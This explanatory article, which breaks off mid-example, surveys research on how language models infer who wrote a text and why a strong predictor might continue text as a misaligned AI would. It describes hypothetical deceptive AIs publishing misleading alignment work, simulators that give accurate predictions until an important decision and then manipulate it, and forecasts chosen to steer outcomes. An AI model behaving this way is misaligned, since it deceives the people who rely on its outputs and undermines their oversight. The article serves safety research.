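# Language models predicting text written by AI systems, including themselves

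## How a text predictor treats the question of who wrote a text

A language model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text given the pieces before it. Developers train these models to predict the text of very large collections of documents. A nurse's forum post continues differently from a teenager's or a press officer's, so a model that predicts text well has to respond in some way to signs of who is writing. People used to write nearly all of this text, but AI systems now write a growing share of what is online, and a model may have to predict text from other AI systems, its own predecessors or itself. AI safety researchers disagree about the consequences. One worry is that a very good predictor could write what a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend) would write, because that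 is the most likely continuation of the text it is given.

### Training, sampling and post-training

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as just a conditional distribution over the next token, a word or fragment of a word, given all the earlier ones. In training, the loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Averaged over many texts, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so overconfidence and excessive caution both increase it. *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the target of this training as Bayes-optimal conditional inference, which means the best possible guess about the rest of a document,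 given the part already visible and everything that can be learned about documents from the training collection.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. A base model only continues documents, but doing that well requires a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked multiplication, where a model needs the algorithm to continue the solution of 347 × 28 correctly. Similarly, continuing a story about two colleagues who want the same job requires some model of what each knows and wants.

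To generate text with a base model, a program draws one token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining does not use this loop, because the model only predicts existing text. Andreas points out that when text is generated in this loop, the writer takes shape token by token instead of being fixed at the start. Suppose the text so far reads "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and the next token drawn is "sentient". A plausible continuation now has to come from the sort of person who believes that rutabagas are sentient, and the model has to predict what else such a person thinks.

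Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. A prompt alone can partly do this, because if the text looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, the most likely next passage is a helpful reply. Developers then adjust the model's parameters, using examples and reinforcement learning, to make the replies they prefer more probable. Marks and colleagues argue that the assistant is still something like a character whose lines the model predicts.

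### Why the loss rewards guessing the author

Andreas illustrates the incentive with a toy encyclopedia. Its authors come in three equally common types. Some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and consists of ten propositions that author believes. Andreas trained a small network of an older design on 10,000 of these articles, without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only the type that believes everything. A simple classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy.

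That figure is about as high as it could be. If A and B are the same size and share no members, an author who believes everything will, by chance, open one article in sixteen with five propositions from the same side. At that point, no reader could tell this author from a partisan. These articles make up about 2% of the total.

The same assumption shows why identifying the author improves prediction. On an article by an A-type author, a predictor that ignored authorship would have to spread its probability over both sets. One that had identified the author could spread it over half as many candidates, giving each true proposition twice the probability. The network had no explicit training on authorship, but guessing the author lowered its loss.

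The general rule is a weighted sum over everyone who might have written the text:

$$P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\text{author}} P(\text{author} \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{author}, \text{text})$$

In the encyclopedia, after one proposition from A, the odds are 2 to 1 that the author is A-type rather than the type that believes everything. The chance that the next proposition comes from B is therefore one third times one half, or one in six. After five propositions from A, the odds rise to 32 to 1, and the chance of a B proposition drops to about 1.5%.

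Bayes' rule gives the first factor in the sum, the probability of an author given the text so far. It is proportional to how common such authors are, multiplied by how likely they would be to write that text. AI authors can gain weight by becoming more common or more likely to write a particular kind of text.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the formula above with "concept" in place of "author", because the hidden variable can also be a topic, a format or a task. They studied prompts made up of several worked examples and proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the weight on wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as examples are added, provided the concepts differ enough from one another. A predictor can therefore become almost certain of the source from a prompt of modest length.

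The formula is an identity of probability theory, though. It holds for any exhaustive list of authors, and an ideal predictor's outputs would agree with it however the predictor produced them. It therefore cannot show that a real network contains anything like a list of possible authors. That requires evidence from networks themselves, and the toy encyclopedia is only a start. Andreas also reports a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues on real text, in which a network learned to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews without seeing the star ratings. One unit tracked, with 92% accuracy, whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that unit at an extreme value, the network generated favourable or hostile reviews, depending on the value. So the network had inferred something about the writer, and that inference controlled what it wrote next.

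An author's individual style can also help identify who wrote a text. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, each on the works of one author, and found that each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by others. They used the method to confirm that R. P. Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, long credited to L. Frank Baum. These results show that differences between authors affect the loss, but not whether a single model trained on everyone's writing distinguishes between authors.

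Current models can evidently tell many authors apart. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single passage, with no tools and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of passages written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These results are strong evidence that a text contains information about who wrote it and that a strong model can extract that information. They do not prove that a model works out the author each time it predicts a token, because the models tested were post-trained assistants answering direct questions, and their accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning.

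### A prompt is an observation

Conditioning a model means fixing part of the text and letting the model predict what would follow if that text existed. Prompting is the familiar way to do this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) counts further training as another way, because training can also narrow the range of documents the model predicts. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this idea, that fine-tuning is only conditioning, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

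A prompt can make a certain kind of document more likely without making the document's claims true. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It replied that no single solution exists, which is a plausible continuation of a document with that title. When they changed the heading to announce a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction declaring that the report presented a full solution. Hubinger and colleagues say they could not tell whether this text was the model's best attempt at a solution or just a prediction of what a report making that claim would look like.

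They call a condition of this kind an observation conditional, and they explain it with an example from earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, in which an AI predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. One can ask this AI what happens next if the camera shows a diamond, but not what happens next if there *is* a diamond, because the footage would look the same if a thief had taken the diamond and put a picture in front of the lens.

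In this picture, a language model's camera is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People and machines write down some of what happens, some of that writing reaches the internet, and a developer scrapes it, filters it and splits it into tokens. A good predictor has to model both the world and this recording process. Given a prompt, it infers which states of the world would most probably have left such a record, then predicts what the record would contain next. A prompt therefore cannot draw out anything that this process could never have recorded, even if the model knows it.

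Time is a hidden variable for a language model, which has to estimate when a document entered the collection just as it has to estimate where the document came from and who wrote it. A predictor of camera footage moves from earlier frames to later ones, but a document's tokens are in reading order. The model's inferences depend on the other information it has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model given the news that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it may infer that he went home to his family, but an earthquake becomes a more plausible explanation if the model's data shows that he grew up in the Bay Area.

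"Author" in the formula is best read as shorthand for the whole situation in which someone or something produced the text. Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a highly capable model would simulate only the writer, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. They expect it to model those surroundings too, in detail where they affect the text and roughly elsewhere.

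### The pure predictor, and three things it might predict

Much of the debate assumes that the model is a pure predictor, and Hubinger and colleagues explicitly state this as an assumption. A pure predictor chooses each output because it is the most accurate prediction available at that point. It does not give a worse answer now to make later questions easier, or act on the world to improve its score. Rival descriptions include a loose bundle of heuristics, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that predicts well only as a means to power. For post-trained models, another is the "shoggoth" of online folklore, an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own ends.

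The assumption fits base models better than assistants. Marks and colleagues report evidence on both sides. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the text as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability exercise and a plan to poison a city's water. It assigned 88% probability to the side that led to the exercise and 1% to the other. Its base model stayed near 50% over many variants of the test. Accurate prediction would give each side of a fair coin equal probability, so the preference came from post-training.

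A model whose only objective is prediction can still produce harmful text. Conjecture's essay distinguishes this objective from those of the agents the model predicts. These agents can have any aims, and the model can predict them as skilfully as its abilities allow. Whether the text is harmful therefore depends on what the model is predicting, and Hubinger and colleagues treat three cases separately.

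When a model predicts text written by another AI, it faces the same authorship problem as with any other text, though the author is unusual. The text comes from outside the model, so the model's output doesn't change the right answer. The worry is that if the other AI is misaligned, an accurate prediction of its next paragraph is something a misaligned AI might write.

Sampling feeds a model's output back to it as input, and a model that recognises its own writing may predict that it will also write what comes next. The correct prediction then depends on what the model itself predicts. If the model assigns 100% probability to being the author, any continuation counts as a correct prediction of what it would write. A probability just below 100% constrains the prediction only slightly. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the model is the author and a 1% chance that a person is, and the model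 gives some word a probability ten percentage points higher than the person's rate of using it. The true probability is then 9.9 points above the person's rate, so the model's prediction is off by only 0.1 points. Hubinger and colleagues regard this mainly as an engineering fault. They argue that a model in this state is useless and that developers will have to fix it for commercial reasons.

A model's predictions can affect the events that a text reports, even when humans write the whole text. For example, a model might predict that next month's newspaper will report a fall in a company's share price. If investors read this prediction and sell, the price will fall and the journalists will report it. There may be several forecasts that would each come true if the model gave them, so requiring the model to be accurate does not by itself determine which one it gives.

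## The view that a strong predictor will write what a misaligned AI would write

Hubinger and colleagues think a model that predicts only human authors, even rare and unusual ones, is fairly safe. They do not think this of a model that predicts AI authors, because some AI systems may be misaligned and future ones may be far more capable than any person. They worry that someone who asks an accurate predictor for work better than people normally produce may get its best guess at what a powerful misaligned AI would write.

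### Why AI authors gain weight

Hubinger and colleagues expect the probability of an AI author to rise through both the base rate and the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The base rate rises because AI systems write more of the online text that goes into training collections. Any document, whatever its quality, then starts with a higher chance of having an AI author.

The quality of a text is also evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely source of such a game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, the source of even an identical game was almost certainly a computer, because the set of players capable of those moves had changed. Where AI is still worse than people, good work is evidence of a human author.

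Hubinger and colleagues argue that as AI systems get better, a predictor will increasingly attribute particularly strong work to an AI, as it already does in chess.

People can publish work under their own names that an AI did partly or mostly. When a document has a human name on it, a predictor therefore has to assign some probability to the author being a person, an AI, or both working together.

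The inference also depends on the date the model assigns to the text. A model trained only on text from before 1990 would have no record of a computer that could outplay the best human chess players. Given an exceptionally strong game, it would have to infer whether people had played it or the record came from a later time with better machines.

### A worked case

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model initially gives a document a 1% chance of having an AI author, and the document then turns out to be extremely good. Suppose that one in 10,000 human texts of its kind is this good, compared with one in 20 AI texts. Suppose also that a tenth of the AI authors are misaligned, and that the misaligned ones write this well as often as the others.

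| Possible author | Weight before reading | Chance of so good a text | Product | Weight after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 17% |
| AI with the intended aims | 0.9% | 0.05 | 0.00045 | 75% |
| Misaligned AI | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 8% |

An AI is 500 times as likely as a person to write the text, so the odds of an AI author change from 99 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 in favour. The chance of an AI author rises from 1% to about 83%, and the chance of a misaligned AI author rises from 0.1% to about 8%.

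About one in twelve continuations sampled from this model will be what the misaligned author would have written next. Someone who samples eight has an even chance of getting at least one such continuation.

If the initial probability of an AI author is 10% instead of 1%, the final probability rises from 83% to 98%. The probability of a misaligned AI author rises only from about 8% to just under 10%, because misaligned AIs are still a tenth of all AI authors. Once the model is fairly sure that an AI wrote the text, further evidence of AI authorship barely increases the danger. The danger then depends mainly on what proportion of capable AI authors the model takes to be misaligned, and on whether the text is more typical of misaligned ones than of the rest.

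### From an AI author to a dangerous text

Hubinger and colleagues' main example concerns the alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend. Suppose a developer conditions a model on a full solution appearing one year from now. Human researchers are unlikely to find one that quickly. A deceptive AI, one that conceals its real aims, is also unlikely to publish a false solution to manipulate the people who use predictors, but the model may assign this a higher probability. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this AI's task would be easy, because it would only have to publish alignment work that would mislead present-day readers if a predictor showed it to them.

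A title alone would not lead a predictor to write what a misaligned AI would write, because the simplest explanation for a document called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" is that somebody is mistaken, joking or writing fiction. To rule out jokes and fiction, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on further observations. For example, the document might stay online for several days that don't include April 1, while experts publish detailed analyses and researchers add cryptographically signed endorsements. Few hoaxers could arrange all this, but a sufficiently capable AI might, so conditioning on these observations can raise the probability that a deceptive AI wrote the document.

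Hubinger and colleagues also mention a milder explanation in a footnote. The model could infer that it is predicting a world where alignment research is further along than in ours. A good solution would be less surprising there, so this possibility limits how strange the model's other explanations need to be.

Even a simple prompt can strengthen the evidence that the author is an AI. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step works partly by making it more likely that the text comes from a good reasoner. Hubinger and colleagues warn that as AI systems become better reasoners than people, this technique will increasingly lead the model to predict an AI author. Developers often state outright in a chatbot's prompt that the next speaker is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a predictor to continue such a dialogue, because the AI it predicts may not be safe.

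A model can predict text from a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, even if no such AI wrote any of its training data. The model only has to give some probability to the hypothesis that one exists or will exist. Observations that people are unlikely to produce then raise that probability. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that models will predict such AIs before any exist.

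That conclusion is stronger than the premises support. A probability can rise a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, and still be too small for anyone to encounter the result in practice. Whether a model predicts what a misaligned AI would write depends on how likely such an author is compared with human authors, mistaken authors and ordinary AI systems, and the argument does not include those probabilities. Even filtering all writing by misaligned AIs out of the training data would not guarantee that a model never predicts such writing.

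The predictor doesn't have to be superhuman either. It only has to understand, as people already do, that misaligned superintelligences are possible and might attempt dangerous things. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an alignment researcher who does their best to behave exactly as such an AI would. They argue that it would be foolish to trust this person's advice, and that hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival.

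Restricting the model to predicting present-day text does not clearly help. There will probably be more powerful AIs in the future than there are now, so when a prompt is set in the future, a less surprising observation is enough to make a deceptive AI the best explanation. But a full alignment solution would be more surprising today than in twenty years, and the model might explain it by supposing that somebody has already built a superintelligence in secret.

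### Safe only where the world was already safe

If the world is on course to build AI systems with the intended aims, an accurate predictor asked for very advanced future work will predict what those systems would write, and its output will probably be safe. If the world is instead on course for misaligned AI, the same request will produce what the misaligned systems would write. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, unless someone finds a way around this, conditioning a predictor does not reduce the overall risk from AI, because it works only where things would have gone well anyway. Most of their proposals are attempts to exclude AI authors, or at least misaligned ones, although the chance that a superintelligence already exists limits how effective these can be.

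The conclusion is strongest for work that people could hardly produce. If one human text in 100 were good enough in the worked case, instead of one in 10,000, and the other numbers stayed the same, the chance of an AI author would be about 5%, and the chance of a misaligned one about 0.5%. A predictor could therefore be fairly safe to use for work that is difficult but humanly possible, even in a world heading for trouble with misaligned AI.

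The conclusion also assumes that the model accurately estimates the share of AIs that are misaligned, since its output depends on that estimate rather than on the real share. A model that overestimates the share could produce dangerous text even if real AI systems were turning out well, and the opposite error could lead to harmless text when they were not.

### How much harm would the prediction do?

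A predictor cannot show more skill than it has. If a model cannot factor a very large number, it will not manage to by predicting a machine that can. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a predictor would not reproduce a superintelligence's output exactly, especially if the predictor was much less intelligent, but they think its best guess could still be dangerous. A wrong inference about the author changes what a model uses its skill for but does not make it more skilled, so the danger depends on how capable the model is. GPT-3.5 would have been an incompetent schemer, but this limit is less reassuring for more capable models.

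The same limit may make a text's quality weaker evidence of who wrote it as the text gets longer. Hubinger and colleagues think that checking work is often easier than producing it, so a model may recognise that a prompt contains work beyond its own ability. But it can only continue that work at its own level. As the model adds weaker text, the document looks less like something a superintelligence wrote, although it may still look like something an AI wrote.

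The imagined AI must also want to mislead the people who read the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues concede that many misaligned AIs would not care about this, but they think it is enough that some would and that the model has learned this. These AIs affect the prediction more if they are more likely to bring about the observation in the prompt. Suppose that one in ten of the misaligned AIs in the worked case wants to deceive the users of predictors. If these AIs are no more likely than others to write the text, they get 0.8% of the weight.

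Hubinger and colleagues argue, however, that a superintelligence that knew what developers would condition on could probably make the world match those conditions. If the deceivers are certain to produce the text, their share rises seventeenfold, to 14%. This increase comes from an assumption about the motives and foresight of hypothetical AIs. Unusual or private prompts should make the lower figure more realistic, because an AI cannot prepare for prompts it does not foresee.

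Hubinger and colleagues adopt the working assumption that it is always fatal to look at what the model predicts a misaligned superintelligence would say. They consider whether developers could make the output safe by accepting only proofs that a computer can check, but they doubt this would work, because people do not know how to verify most of what they want from a powerful AI. Any checking system may also have flaws, especially if a person eventually reads the output.

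Mathematicians can rely on a theorem once a computer has checked every step of its proof, regardless of who or what found the proof. No comparable test exists for a research strategy, political advice or a plan for aligning the next model.

Even so, "always fatal" is a rule for choosing between safety methods, and Hubinger and colleagues don't measure the harm. The rule is reasonable for people looking for methods that avoid the problem altogether, but it is probably too strong as a description. A misaligned AI that wants people's trust has good reason to write accurate, useful text most of the time, so on most subjects a prediction of its writing would be much the same as a prediction of an aligned AI's. The danger is in the texts where the two would differ, which a reader may not be able to identify.

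### The simulation argument

In its most extreme form, the argument extends beyond a single document to everything the model has observed. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from one's own existence as an observer, not to the company.) A predictor might come to suspect that its data came from a simulation run by an AI. It might then predict that those in charge of the simulation were about to change something, and its output would follow what it thought they wanted.

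Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this suspicion could arise. The model might consider simulations likely from the start, for example because a future misaligned AI would have reason to run many simulations of the model to influence it. Or a prompt might contain something too convenient to be chance, such as a random number generator producing exactly the number the developers needed.

The theoretical version goes back to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. It concerns Solomonoff prediction, an idealised method of forecasting that treats every possible computer program as a potential explanation of the data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes how the method favours simple hypotheses. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the data. The resulting "universal prior" gives a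 string of data *x* the probability

$$P(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over all programs *p* that print *x*, and *ℓ(p)* is the length of each program in bits. Every additional bit halves a program's weight. To make a forecast, one discards the programs that disagree with the data so far and takes a weighted vote among the rest. This is the authorship formula again, with programs in place of authors. The time a program takes to run makes no difference to its weight.

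*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how people might use such a predictor. Someone is going to spend a year thinking in a sealed room and then write down the results. The developers ask the predictor to predict what that person will write, which would give them the results of a year's thought immediately.

Many programs could predict what the person will write. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists several for a similar case. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, and another simulates the whole Earth. A third simulates the universe from its beginning and then picks out the person's typing. This program may be shorter than the one for the Earth, because the universe probably began in a simpler state, but picking out one person in it takes a lot of information. The last program simulates a different universe, whose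 inhabitants have reason to simulate ours.

This last program may be short, even though it sounds far more complicated than the others, because it only has to specify some simple physical laws, a starting state and a rule for reading data out of the result. If intelligent life evolves in that universe, the inhabitants can work out where our predictor is and what it is about to observe. Their reasoning takes time, but the universal prior penalizes a program's length, not its running time. If they want to influence our world, their best strategy is to supply accurate predictions until someone relies on the predictor for an important decision, and then to supply whatever prediction serves their purposes.

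Xu roughly estimates the length using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. The shortest known programs for the game take only a few bytes. Adding a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and a rule for reading out one cell brings Xu's estimate to about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. Xu guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to specify that somebody is using a particular version of the universal prior for an important decision. By this estimate, the inhabitants' universe is a tiny part of the total description.

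The inhabitants also have an advantage called the anthropic update. They need to predict well only in universes where someone is using the universal prior in a form that favours the inhabitants' own universe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes qualify. Concentrating on those gains the inhabitants the equivalent of 20 to 30 bits, and they gain about 10 more if only one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Xu acknowledges that these numbers are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them.

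### Replies to the simulation argument

One objection is that a program that predicts accurately and then misbehaves must be longer than one that only predicts accurately. Xu answers that nobody has to write the misbehaviour into the program, because the inhabitants would choose it themselves. Another is that groups with conflicting aims would cancel each other out. Xu replies that a single simple universe might dominate any given decision, or that a hundred equally influential groups could each act with a probability of 1%.

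It is also unclear how the inhabitants could control the output, since they cannot tell from anything they observe which part of their universe the program reads out. Xu suggests that they could work out the simplest ways of reading data from their universe and send the same message through many of them. This would have to be more effective than the ordinary program that locates the real person in our universe. Xu argues that the ordinary program also needs a complicated rule for finding its data, so the difficulty applies to both programs.

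A deeper objection is that no program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so no inhabitant of a program can simulate a person who is using it. The inhabitants could influence the predictions of this ideal method, but they couldn't understand it well enough to steer them. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that they could at best simulate someone who was using a practical approximation. But practical methods have to give answers in reasonable time, so they would favour fast programs and give little weight to the inhabitants' program, which has to run an entire universe before making its first prediction.

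A reader replied to nostalgebraist that partial understanding may be enough. The reader gave the analogy of one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess how officials decide whom to trust and exploit this without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that even a very small departure from an idealised model can change what happens, just as the thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing affects its flight. The exchange did not establish that the kind of partial understanding needed is possible.

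Neth's paper raises a related difficulty for the ideal method. The universal prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and it is uncomputable. Its defenders answer that different versions converge as data accumulates and that computable approximations exist, but Neth argues that these two answers are in tension. Both problems affect the simulation argument, since the anthropic update exploits differences between versions and any real predictor must be an approximation.

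Wyeth was at first sceptical but later partly persuaded, as *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains. Wyeth had thought that if the universal prior gave simulations substantial probability, people should too, in which case nobody was attacking anything. But Solomonoff prediction does not start by assuming that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, whereas people know this about any predictor they build. It might therefore assign a low probability to its data coming from a machine's sensors and favour an exotic explanation, such as a civilisation that deliberately simulates predictors.

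Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's argument for how such explanations could add up. In Dai's example, one universe runs a trillion simulations of another with the same physical laws. Each simulation takes about as many bits to specify as the original, so together they far outweigh it. But Wyeth notes that the predictor also has to specify when the simulators will intervene, and each important moment that passes without an intervention counts against the simulation explanations. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the predictor should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind, although that could take many years.

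The scenario also depends on several demanding conditions. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early. The simulators must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enormous computing power, and they may also need to coordinate with rivals. Our own universe must be computable, and the predictor must be able to reason about theirs. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

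### Whether it applies to real predictors

Some contributors think the universal prior is a distraction. A long review beneath Xu's essay argues that the problem could affect any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations and can reason about which kinds of civilisation are likely to exist. If so, the problem could arise even though nobody can build a Solomonoff predictor.

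*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives an example that does not involve the universal prior. An honest AI oracle has to forecast whether, ten years from now, the president will approve of going to war with an alien civilisation or of surrendering to its demands. On ordinary evidence, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulations of this decisive moment probably outnumber the real one, and that most simulators would probably have values closer to the aliens'. Those simulators would presumably show a satisfied president if the oracle advised surrender, so the oracle forecasts that surrender will win approval.

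Matolcsi blames the way the humans use the oracle. They ask how probable a good outcome is, when they should also consider how much is at stake in each case. A decision in the real world might affect a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects very little. Someone who considered this would act mainly as if the world were real, even if they believed it probably wasn't. Matolcsi doesn't expect any of this to matter in practice in the near or medium term, because truthful oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

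Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a language model might represent the source of its data. It might represent the source as something fixed and physical, such as the pages that certain websites carried between 2015 and 2022. Such a model could leave the details uncertain, but it would never predict the output of some other source inside a simulation. Or the model might be what they call a general inductor, which treats the source itself as unknown and considers every process that could have generated the data. Its hypotheses would then include simulations, as they do in Solomonoff prediction.

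Ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping track of simulations, but Hubinger and colleagues think a model might do so anyway, because a very general method of searching for explanations would cover simulations automatically. They suspect that a model with such a method may even be simpler, since it does not need a built-in description of a particular source. Careful prompting would help little, because anything in a prompt could also happen in a simulation. They think developers would probably have to examine the network's internal workings to be confident that it had the fixed, physical idea of its source.

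## The view that a predictor's influence on its own subject is the danger

The worry about misaligned authors assumes that a text has a correct continuation regardless of what the model predicts. That assumption fails when the prediction affects what happens.

The extreme case is a model that is certain it is continuing its own text. Any prediction it makes is then correct, but some predictions have a lower loss than others. Suppose there are two possible next words, and the model gives the first a probability *p*. Squared-error loss is the square of the difference between *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the first word appears and 0 if it doesn't. The average loss is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 if the words are equally likely and zero if either is certain. The logarithmic loss used to train language models is also zero when either word is certain. A model that reduced its loss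 by any available means could therefore write the same word forever.

Training a model on its own output can have the same result without any such strategy. If a program repeatedly samples a word from the model and trains the model on it, a chance run of one word makes that word more likely to come up again. The model may end up assigning all probability to a single word.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

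Most predictions have less influence than this. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses "performative" for predictions that affect what they predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let *f*(*p*) be the true probability of an event after someone announces the forecast *p*. If the announcement has no effect, *f*(*p*) is the same number for every *p*, and that number is the only accurate forecast. Otherwise, a forecast is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that it is still true after people hear it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, or a self-fulfilling prophecy. In pure self-prediction, every *p* is a fixed point.

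Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat fixed points as the standard of honesty because readers can rely on such forecasts when making decisions. At least one fixed point exists if *f* is continuous, and exactly one exists if any change in the forecast changes the true probability by a smaller amount.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made the problem widely known among alignment researchers. Its characters argue about how a general-purpose prediction machine will behave. An intern says that several forecasts might each come true if announced, so the machine would have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what happened, so its forecasts might cycle instead of settling on a fixed point. An economist compares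 the machine to a prediction market, in which traders can profit by causing events that the market did not expect. This would create an incentive to make the world less predictable. Demski later explained that he didn't mean any of the characters to be right, because the behaviour depends on details of how the machine learns.

John Maxwell eventually concluded that a machine can be dangerous in this way without knowing that it is the source of the forecasts. In a reply to Demski, he had started from the view that ordinary learning algorithms have no such self-awareness and look for patterns in data about themselves just as they would in any other data. He then offered a prize for an account of how a machine like this could go wrong.

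Suppose the machine has learned that a certain device makes forecasts that always come true. The machine predicts by composing a story about the future and revising whatever seems implausible. A story in which the device is wrong is implausible, so the machine changes the device's forecast to match the events. People in the story now hear a different forecast and act differently, so the machine has to revise the events too. The revisions stop at a fixed point, where the forecast and the events agree. The device could be the machine itself, even if the machine never identifies it as such. Maxwell conceded that not every method of searching for a plausible story would have this result.

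Repetition alone might also be enough. If operators keep asking the same question, and the machine treats its last answer as part of the news each time, its answers may shift until they settle on one.

One objection to Maxwell's starting point is that a network whose data includes its own forecasts has to represent the process that produced them. Reusing its existing forecasting machinery would be simpler than storing a second description of it. Maxwell answered that a network could reuse that machinery without identifying the forecaster in its data as itself.

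### What the lowest loss rewards

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that honest reporting is the best strategy when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error and logarithmic loss are both proper scoring rules, but neither reliably rewards honesty when the forecast does affect the outcome.

Suppose that *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*. The event might be a shortage of some product, which has a 20% chance of happening if nobody expects it and becomes more likely as forecasts send people to the shops. The honest forecast is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The expected squared-error loss is

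$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.2 + 0.1p$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0. The forecast with the lowest loss therefore rules out a shortage, although the true chance after that announcement is 20%.

This happens because the loss is the sum of the forecast's inaccuracy, (*p* − *f*(*p*))², and the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfectly accurate forecast, *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

| Forecast | True chance | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
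|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Changing the forecast from 0.4 to zero adds 0.04 of inaccuracy but removes 0.08 of uncertainty. The false forecast also halves the chance of a shortage, so in this case it does some good. But if the event were the success of a vaccination campaign, with the same numbers, a forecast that put people off would score better.

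Under logarithmic loss, a forecast of zero is never best for something that might happen, because the loss would be infinite if it happened. With the same *f*, the loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.18, where the true chance is about 0.29, so the distortion is smaller but still substantial.

The gap between the honest forecast and the one with the lowest squared-error loss shrinks when the forecast has less influence. If a forecast of *p* makes the true chance *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.25*p*, the honest forecast is still 0.4, but the one with the lowest loss is 0.35, which makes the true chance about 0.39.

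A forecaster limited to honest answers still has a choice when there are several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would be accurate once announced. Suppose a bank's customers withdraw their money if they expect others to do so, and that forecasts of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 for a bank run are all fixed points. The expected squared error at a fixed point *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which gives 0.0475, 0.25 and 0.0475. A forecaster minimising this error would avoid 0.5 but have no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run unlikely over the one that makes it likely.

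Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar example, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the formula is

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

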